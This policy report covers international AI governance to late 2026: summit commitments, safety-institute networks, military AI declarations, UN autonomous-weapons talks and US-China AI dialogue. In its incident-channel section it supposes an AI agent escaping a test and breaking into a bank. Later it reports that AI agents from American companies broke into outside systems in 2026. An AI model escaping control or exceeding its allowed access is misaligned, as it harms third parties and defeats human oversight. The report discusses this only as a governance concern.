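In Seoul, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish plans for handling severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep those risks below limits they had set. Zhipu signed even though the Chinese government did not sign the summit's declarations. The governments in Seoul and Paris only noted these promises, and the New Delhi declaration leaves them out. By late 2026, the duty to publish such plans was most firmly established in California, where the law imposes it on the largest developers. Companies made new voluntary commitments in New Delhi, but Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes one about sharing evidence on how people use AI, which is much weaker than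 a promise not to release a dangerous model.

The summits also led governments to cooperate on testing. The United States announced its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley (Privacy Laws & Business, *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI*, 2023). In Seoul, the leaders attached the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024) to their declaration and agreed to launch a network of such institutes (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

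In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlights the missing word. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain, whose own institute gives it some influence in the field, became coordinator. The network was still active in July 2026, when the AI Security Institute (2026), the British member, described a meeting in Seoul and the first joint guidance on best practice. The Trump administration has therefore kept working with other governments on practical testing while avoiding the word "safety". China is not a member,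 so the network does not show that rivals can do this work together.

The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The center's future role is uncertain. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary system in which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order puts the Treasury and security agencies in charge and gives the center's parent agency only a consultative role.

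The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by independent experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also originated at the Bletchley summit. New editions appeared shortly before the Paris and New Delhi summits, but neither summit's declaration mentions the report. It has influenced specialists more. Participants in a policy dialogue in July 2026 thought that international discussions of AI risk were converging, partly because of this report and a newer one from a UN scientific panel. Both reports cover biological threats and disruption to jobs, and both find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. Some of this agreement is to be expected, since Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel.

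Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on June 21 and 22, 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The organizers want to promote prosperity as well as "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), so the official description at least mentions safety again. They have appointed Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to help shape the agenda. Switzerland also wants to discuss how developing countries can take part in AI, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

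## Military AI declarations and the talks on autonomous weapons

Armed forces prepare to fight particular enemies, so the race frame has a stronger basis in military AI than in any other part of AI policy. A commander who obeys a limit that the enemy ignores may lose soldiers or the war. Governments have discussed such limits in a separate series of summits, which produce voluntary principles for all military uses of AI, and in UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The four AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi did not try to set limits on military AI.

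### Three summits and an American declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea, both middle powers, started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 2,000 delegates came to the first one, in The Hague in February 2023 (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). Governments issued a call to action there in which they recognized that each state uses military AI differently and invited companies, academics and campaigners to keep discussing it (REAIM, 2023). According to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, 57 states agreed to the call, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported critics' complaints that the call did not deal with AI-guided drones.

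At the same summit, the United States presented its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, while China recommended working through the UN. The State Department issued a revised version in November 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by late 2024. They agreed to review new systems for legality, test them, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The revised version omitted a line from the February draft about keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

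The declaration is fairly good evidence for the leadership argument, since dozens of states adopted wording that the leading military power had written. But China and Russia, the countries whose restraint would matter most to American planners, did not endorse it.

At the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, governments agreed more specifically that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. They also backed legal reviews and better management of military data, according to RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) reports that 61 of the 96 countries present endorsed this "blueprint". China did not endorse it. The headline of Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) suggests that China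 objected to the nuclear passage, but two months later Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle in an understanding with President Biden. China seems to have objected to something else, perhaps the forum or the rest of the text.

Neither the United States nor China signed the declaration at the third REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45 signatories. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that the signatories left out three of an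 expert commission's five main recommendations, including a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons.

| Text | States endorsing | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, February 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| US Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña pathways, February 2026 | 45 by mid-2026 | No | No |

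All four texts are non-binding, so signing one would not have forced any army to fight with worse weapons. Reuters reported two other reasons for the poor result in A Coruña. Delegates said quarrels between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign anything jointly. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

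The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, whose country signed, did blame rivalry. He said governments were caught in a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves when their adversaries might not. He also said that "Russia and China are moving very fast", which he took as a reason both to develop military AI faster and to work harder on its responsible use.

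The American refusal had more to do with the change of government in Washington than with any change in China. The Biden administration wrote one of these texts and signed two others when China was already a rival. Later the same month, the Trump administration did endorse a joint statement on AI, the New Delhi declaration, which contained no promises about weapons.

### How one state can block a treaty

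The talks on autonomous weapons could produce binding rules. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. Its separate protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other subjects. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single state, such as Russia, can block a protocol that the other 127 want.

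A state can usually block or weaken a treaty without openly rejecting it, by disputing the agenda until little time remains or by making its consent depend on changes to the text. The majority often gives way because it prefers a weak agreement to none. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2025) describes how some states prevented debate at past meetings by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites a report in the *Guardian* that CCW members have passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. Their latest protocol, from 2003, is about clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

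In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That wording let opponents of a treaty take part without conceding that there would be one. The group's Dutch chair circulated successive drafts. By September 2025, 42 countries were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and a year later more than 70 were.

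The experts met to finish their report in early September 2026. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported that Washington had formally approached at least six countries to win support for its position. A senior diplomat told her that this position had hardened over the previous six months. *The Washington Post* then described the last day of the talks, and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarizes its account. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors. They removed requirements that:

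- autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way;
- states consider ethics when using them;
- humans review targets identified by AI before an attack.

Human Rights Watch added that the final text no longer covered the design and development of weapons, or the ability to explain and trace a system's decisions. The text still called for human control and judgment. All 128 countries accepted it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

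*美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out that several of the deleted safeguards resembled rules the Pentagon already applied to itself under a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. Trump had ordered an update of that directive in June, and the Pentagon had not released the new version by late September. American diplomats may have been making room for looser rules at home, or they may have been content with the safeguards as American policy but unwilling to make them an international standard. Either way, the deletions freed Russia as much as the United States, which is strange for a government that worries mainly about what its rivals will do.

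### The November 2026 review conference

The members met again from November 16 to 20, 2026, to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for one. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account is detailed and fits the outcome. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, but a clear majority still backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had added alternatives to the plan's main terms, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate". On Friday night the majority made a series of concessions, and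 the "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Around 2:00 on Saturday morning, a draft still called for states to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by 3:30 the draft contained neither.

The members told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will then decide whether to make it binding, and any state will again be able to object. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to agree on a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

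### Votes in the General Assembly

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions on weapons are not binding. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later. Records from the UN and counts such as Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) give these results:

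| Year | Committee: for | Committee: against | Committee: abstained | Full Assembly: for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | 152 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | 166 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | 164 |

In 2026, 163 states voted in favor in committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Small changes in these totals mean little, because some delegations miss either the committee vote or the vote in the full Assembly. In 2024, the total rose from 161 in committee to 166 in the Assembly because five states, including Botswana and Grenada, recorded a yes only in the Assembly, according to Podar (2024) in *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

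In 2023, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the resolution in committee, China and Israel abstained, and the United States voted in favor. Two years later, the United States joined Russia in opposing two related resolutions, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The committee approved the first, on military AI in general, by 166 votes to 5. It approved the second, on AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons, by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions. RSIS adds that no nuclear-armed state voted for the nuclear resolution, so China did not support it either.

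### The reasons states gave

At the review conference, the United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it called for balancing humanitarian concerns against defense interests. The United States also considers existing law sufficient, and Le Poidevin reports that India and Turkey agree. Supporters of a treaty reply that governments wrote those laws for human decisions, not automated targeting.

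The official argument is therefore about law and does not mention falling behind. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence said openly in 2021 that it doubted Russia and China would obey a ban. Diplomats may share that doubt but avoid voicing it in front of Russian and Chinese delegates. *凤凰网* also quotes the East Asia Institute, a South Korean think tank, which attributes the outcome to the Trump administration's skepticism about international oversight of AI and to Russia's distrust of rules led by the West. A state could have either motive without believing that AI is a race.

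Advocates of limits also use race language, and for them the race is the reason to have a treaty. In ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, Guterres and the president of the Red Cross committee warn that "a race toward greater autonomy in weapons systems is already well underway". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that the Assembly's 2025 resolution mentions the "risk of an emerging arms race". So describing military AI as a race does not by itself turn people against rules, though it may when the speaker expects to win.

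### Is "arms race" the right description?

Heather Roff, a specialist in the ethics of military technology, argued in *The Frame Problem* (2019) that competition in AI is not an arms race, because AI is a set of techniques that countries use throughout their economies, and investing in it is not the same as stockpiling a weapon. Roff warned that treating this broad competition as an arms race could worsen relations and make conflict more likely.

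Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, also argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military competition in AI was not an arms race. Scholars usually reserve the term for rivals that push each other into unusually fast growth in arms spending, and AI took up less than 1% of the American defense budget at the time. Scharre compared AI to general-purpose technologies such as electricity. He still feared that commanders who believed they were in a race would skimp on testing and deploy unsafe systems, and that faster warfare would leave people with less control over events.

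Both critics are more persuasive about AI as a whole than about autonomous weapons. A drone that chooses its own targets is a weapon that rivals can stockpile. The American war with Iran in 2026 better illustrates their point. *The Washington Post* reported that the US military used a chatbot made by Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Companies use the same kind of model to write software and answer customers' questions, and a treaty could hardly limit how many such models a country has.

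US policy soon gave grounds for Scharre's worry about testing. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He wanted the newest commercial models in military hands within 30 days of their public release. He also told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...", where alignment means making AI do what people intend. This comes close to the definition of an actual race, because it accepts less caution for fear of being slow. It is still an instruction to American forces, not a position on treaties. The diplomat who saw the American position harden was describing the months after the strategy came out, but the strategy may not have been the cause. The war with Iran also began early in 2026, and the United States had been opposing UN resolutions on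 military AI since November 2025.

### Restraint that nobody can check

Opponents of limits on autonomous weapons can accept everything Roff and Scharre wrote and keep their position. Suppose one army requires a person to approve each strike and its enemy does not. When jamming cuts the radio link between drone and operator, the first army's drones have to hold fire or turn back, while the enemy's continue to their targets. An inspector could not tell the two kinds of drone apart by looking at them, because the difference may be entirely in the software, which an army could change overnight. This makes the security dilemma worse, because even an honest government has trouble proving that it is showing restraint.

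The argument is strong against restraint by one side alone but weaker against a treaty, which would at least give both sides the same duties. States have also accepted some weapons bans that they had few ways to check. The convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and the United States, Russia and China have all joined it. The deleted passages on tracing decisions could have helped investigators determine afterwards whether a machine or a person chose a target. Such tracing would fall well short of proof in advance, and a government could falsify its records, but states mainly worried about cheating had little reason to remove those passages.

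### Earlier refusals of weapons treaties

Military powers rejected limits on useful weapons long before anyone spoke of an AI race. The United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions. The United States wanted to keep mines to defend South Korea. All three did join the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, under which inspectors visit chemical plants and watch the destruction of stockpiles. They have tended to give up weapons they did not expect to need, or whose destruction they could verify. Many commanders consider autonomous drones useful, and their software is hard to verify.

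The legal objection to a treaty on autonomous weapons is also older than the race frame. In April 2015, the British Foreign Office told the *Guardian* that "international humanitarian law already provides sufficient regulation for this area". That was more than two years before China's national AI plan and Putin's remark about ruling the world. The United States and Russia were using essentially the same argument in 2026. So the race frame did not create the opposition to a treaty, and there would probably be no binding protocol today even without it.

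The frame could better explain why the United States also stopped supporting voluntary texts. Biden's officials opposed a treaty but were willing to write and sign non-binding principles. Trump's officials would not sign at A Coruña, and they deleted safeguards from a document that had no legal force. Both administrations faced the same rival, so rivalry alone does not explain the change well. The new administration's belief in speed and its dislike of international oversight may both have contributed, but the public evidence does not separate their effects.

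Supporters of a treaty could now leave the convention and write one among themselves. Landmine campaigners did this in the 1990s, when Canada, which was not a great military power, invited willing states to sign a ban in Ottawa. That success counts against the participation argument, since Canada's influence came from organizing the talks rather than from developing the weapon. But such a treaty also depends on its members continuing to feel safe. ThePrint reported that several European states have recently withdrawn from the landmine ban because of the threat from Russia. Finland, one of those states, nevertheless endorsed the voluntary principles at A Coruña.

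## The United States and China negotiate while competing

The Trump administration strongly promotes the idea that AI is a race, but it has still negotiated with China about AI. Trump met Xi Jinping three times in 2026, and during the year their governments set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. These talks are the best evidence that a government can promote the race frame and still reach agreements with its rival. But the two sides have put little in writing, and some of the reported results rest only on statements by American officials.

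### The first talks, under Biden

An account from Fudan University traces the two governments' AI talks to Joe Biden and Xi's summit in San Francisco in November 2023. Officials held the first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on their technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was president.

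On November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The promise was easy to make because it required no inspections and neither leader wanted to hand that decision to a machine. But it was the first time the two countries had agreed on any limit to military AI, and it came two years after Biden restricted chip exports to China.

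### Beijing and Washington in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers Boeing aircraft, beef and rare earths but not AI. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful AI models away from "nonstate actors", a term that includes criminals and terrorists. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed on May 19 that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, but it does not mention a protocol.

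Little happened over the summer. Just before Xi's return visit, Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides had signed nothing on AI. On September 20, Bessent discussed AI with Vice Premier He Lifeng during trade talks in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the discussion in a single sentence. China's commerce ministry later called the discussion the first AI dialogue, apparently counting from the May agreement rather than from Geneva. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Bessent proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

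Trump sounded much less interested. On September 24, the morning of his talks with Xi in Washington, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way. Xi seemed to disagree. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports him saying that the two countries may compete in AI but may cooperate even more, and that they should prevent its misuse together. He also wanted them to draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other". That was probably a complaint about chip controls, since Roytburg lists looser controls among Xi's main requests for the visit.

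ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' separate accounts of the results. Both accounts describe a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", which allowed for an earlier meeting, while the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026".

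The White House also called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese text uses "AI Dialogue". Since that month the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" for AI in general. Neither text commits the two countries to discuss AI far more capable than people, although the name could suggest that they are negotiating over it. The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to use the new term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but Chinese officials kept saying "AI".

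AI is a minor item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), where it comes seventh, between drug enforcement and two pandas for Zoo Atlanta. The same list includes a promise to conclude "as soon as possible" a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces, which could matter as much for safety. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes no major breakthroughs at the summit. It quotes Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, who thought that regular contact between officials and militaries might make the calmer relationship last.

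It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November or, if it did, what came of it. Around November 10, Bessent said that the two countries had begun important work "by establishing a new dialogue", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Neither his statement nor the Chinese accounts of the leaders' meeting on November 19 mentions a session of the dialogue.

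### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

That meeting took place in Shenzhen during the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 Pacific economies. It lasted about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The meeting reportedly produced two agreements on AI, and the evidence for both is what Americans told television interviewers.

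Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Without any mention of what the guardrails should prevent, the agreement gives officials on both sides almost nothing to carry out.

Bessent was more specific the next day on CNBC. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he gives several versions of the second agreement. The broadest is that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that involve AI, and the narrowest is that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The broad version would require a person to take part each time a drone chose a target, while the narrow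 one would allow a general to order an offensive and leave every later choice of target to machines. The narrow version fits American policy better, because American diplomats had recently helped to delete human review of AI-identified targets from a UN text.

The Chinese accounts contain neither agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks for more coordination against AI's safety risks and says that AI must always remain under human control. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), a fuller report in Chinese, adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence", which makes AI sound like something to trade. It is odd that Beijing left out a broader promise about military AI, since it published the nuclear understanding itself in 2024. It may have wanted to keep its account short, and "human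 control" could include weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the promise would work.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | What nobody has defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | In writing: humans control decisions to use nuclear weapons | The same, in writing | How either side could prove it |
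| Beijing, May 2026 | Not in the fact sheet; Bessent speaks of a protocol on nonstate actors | Foreign Ministry confirms a dialogue | What the protocol would require |
| Washington, September 2026 | In writing: a dialogue and an incident channel | The same, in writing | Which incidents count and what to report |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | In interviews: "minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions | In writing: Xi's call for coordination and human control | "Minimum", "major" and "involved" |

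### When to warn the other side

The incident channel is the most practical of these results. Bessent's November remarks suggest the two countries were still building it, and Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

If an AI agent escaped from a test at an American company and broke into a Chinese bank, the company might need days to work out what had happened and might not tell the government at once. American officials would then have to decide whether to warn China, whether to name the model, and whether to describe the security flaw the agent had used, which American intelligence agencies might want to exploit themselves. If the bank noticed first, Chinese officials would have to decide whether to believe the attack was an accident. According to a text from Tsinghua CISS, a security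 research center in Beijing, governments that already distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

A channel can help in such a case even without a list of incidents, because officials who want to explain themselves will know whom to contact. A list would matter more if a government preferred to stay silent, which it could now do without breaking any published promise.

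### Chips, copied models and opposition to global rules

The two countries kept competing throughout the talks. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Trump loosened them in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. That decision is hard to explain if he thought the chips would decide a race America had to win. According to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because China is trying to build its own chips.

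On November 16, 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again. AsiaOne reports that the new restrictions also cover chips in overseas data centers. Chinese companies had been able to rent time there on advanced chips they could not import.

Xi met Trump in Shenzhen despite the chip controls. China had responded differently in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. Its decision to keep talking this time suggests that it values the AI talks, the trade truce or the relationship with Trump enough to tolerate the chip controls.

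The two countries were also quarrelling over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Before the Beijing summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese groups in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On September 8, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three American security agencies made a similar accusation against six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

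In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Developers everywhere use it, and it is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, it is hard to keep a technical lead while selling access to the leading models, which is a problem for any plan that relies on such a lead to write the rules.

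Trump also continued to reject international regulation. On November 19, the same day he spoke of minimum guardrails, he told APEC leaders that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance adds that he said he would not allow such rules. The two positions are compatible if he accepts loose understandings with one powerful rival but objects to rules that many countries write. That would be bad for smaller states, because the two largest developers could settle the issues they cared about without them.

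### Why the two governments talked

Bessent has said the talks were possible because the United States is ahead in AI. This is a version of the leadership argument, which holds that a country that is ahead can discuss safety without fearing that its rival is only stalling, and that the country behind has a reason to listen. The 2013 model of racing teams gives this some support, since in it a front-runner takes more care as its lead grows.

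The dates don't support Bessent very well. America was also ahead in 2024 and 2025, yet two years passed between the Geneva talks and the Beijing summit. Berkowitz reads the September agreement in almost the opposite way, as an admission that China is serious competition. The United States also didn't use its lead to set any terms. The September texts set no rules on how either country develops AI, and China did not get the looser chip controls it wanted, so there is no sign that the United States traded technology for restraint. Bessent could reply that a lead is necessary for talks but not sufficient. Testing that would require seeing how Washington behaves when it is behind.

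A second explanation is that both governments fear what advanced models could do in the wrong hands, especially in cyberattacks. This fits the talks much better, since Bessent's protocol was about nonstate actors and his September proposal was about security incidents. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also mentioned terrorist attacks as a danger to both countries. The fear has limits, since Trump had called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax ten days before he received Xi, though he could still worry about smaller threats, such as an attack on a power grid.

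Shared fear does not fully explain the timing either, because the leaders had agreed to a dialogue before AI agents from American companies broke into outside computer systems in the summer of 2026. Those incidents may have helped turn a general plan to talk into a plan for an incident channel.

A more ordinary explanation for the timing is that relations were improving. In 2026 the AI talks accompanied a tariff truce, farm purchases and a new Board of Trade, and Bessent and He handled AI in the same meetings as trade. The Geneva talks similarly came out of a summit that Biden and Xi held to repair relations. If this is right, AI diplomacy depends more on the overall relationship than on how leaders describe AI, and a new dispute over tariffs or Taiwan could end it.

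None of these explanations requires either side to give up the race frame, and the Americans kept it. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, then said the promise about military operations had "nothing to do with competition". The agreements probably became acceptable in Washington because officials treated a few subjects as outside the race and kept competing on everything else.

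The method works only for subjects that don't affect the speed of AI development. Warning a rival about an accident doesn't delay anyone's next model, but a limit on training would, and so would the slower pace that some American AI executives had asked for that September. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but consider AI so important to their competition that bold joint action is very difficult. The 2026 talks show that race language doesn't rule out all agreement. They provide little evidence about whether it rules out agreements that would slow the race, since there is no public sign that either government has proposed one to the other.

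### The hotline and the space race

People who hope for more from the AI talks often point to the Cold War. President Kennedy committed the United States to landing on the Moon in May 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union had put the first person in space. In October 1962 the two countries came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and some messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline, and in August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Outer Space Treaty followed in 1967. Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc throughout this period, so today's chip controls do not show that the AI talks are a sham.

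The incident channel resembles the hotline, and according to Berkowitz some people have compared it to a "red telephone". The hotline was originally a teleprinter link, because written messages gave each side time to translate and think. It did not limit either side's weapons, and it had no list of emergencies. Eight years later, in a separate 1971 agreement, Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. The AI channel still lacks an equivalent promise.

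The comparison is weaker in other ways. The American and Soviet governments owned their missiles and could usually find out what their own forces had done. Private companies run most frontier AI, so a government may learn about an accident late or not at all. Outsiders can also copy an open model and use it from a third country. Radar can show where a missile was launched, but the source of a cyberattack may stay uncertain for weeks, which makes a message denying responsibility much less reassuring.

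China's record with crisis lines is another reason for doubt. In February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two defense ministers. China refused, even though a line for such calls already existed.

The Outer Space Treaty is a poorer precedent than the hotline. Nuclear weapons in orbit would have been expensive and less accurate than missiles on the ground, so the two powers gave up something they did not badly want. Even then, the Soviet Union kept testing a weapon designed to travel partway around the Earth, and Washington accepted that a partial orbit did not break the treaty. By contrast, both the United States and China are competing to build the most capable AI models, and companies in each country already earn money from them. A treaty limiting those models would be closer to a ban on Moon rockets in 1967,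 which neither side proposed.

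## China's plans for global AI rules and the talks at the United Nations

Chinese leaders seldom call AI a race when they address other countries. In July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should be a "symphony of global collaboration" and not one country's "solo performance", according to *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. But his government has evidently spent three years competing to influence the rules. It has published principles for governing AI and a plan for putting them into practice, and it is setting up an international organization in Shanghai.

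### From a list of principles to an organization

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on October 18, 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure program. The United States had tightened its chip export controls the day before. China sent the text to the UN within a week, with the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*.

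The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) calls for every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. It wants developing countries to have more say, humans to keep control of AI, and governments to test systems according to their risk. It also supports UN talks on an international institution to govern AI. It opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that hold back other countries, which sounds like a complaint about the chip controls. It also says suppliers should strictly obey the laws of the countries they sell AI to, which would help governments enforce censorship as well as privacy protections.

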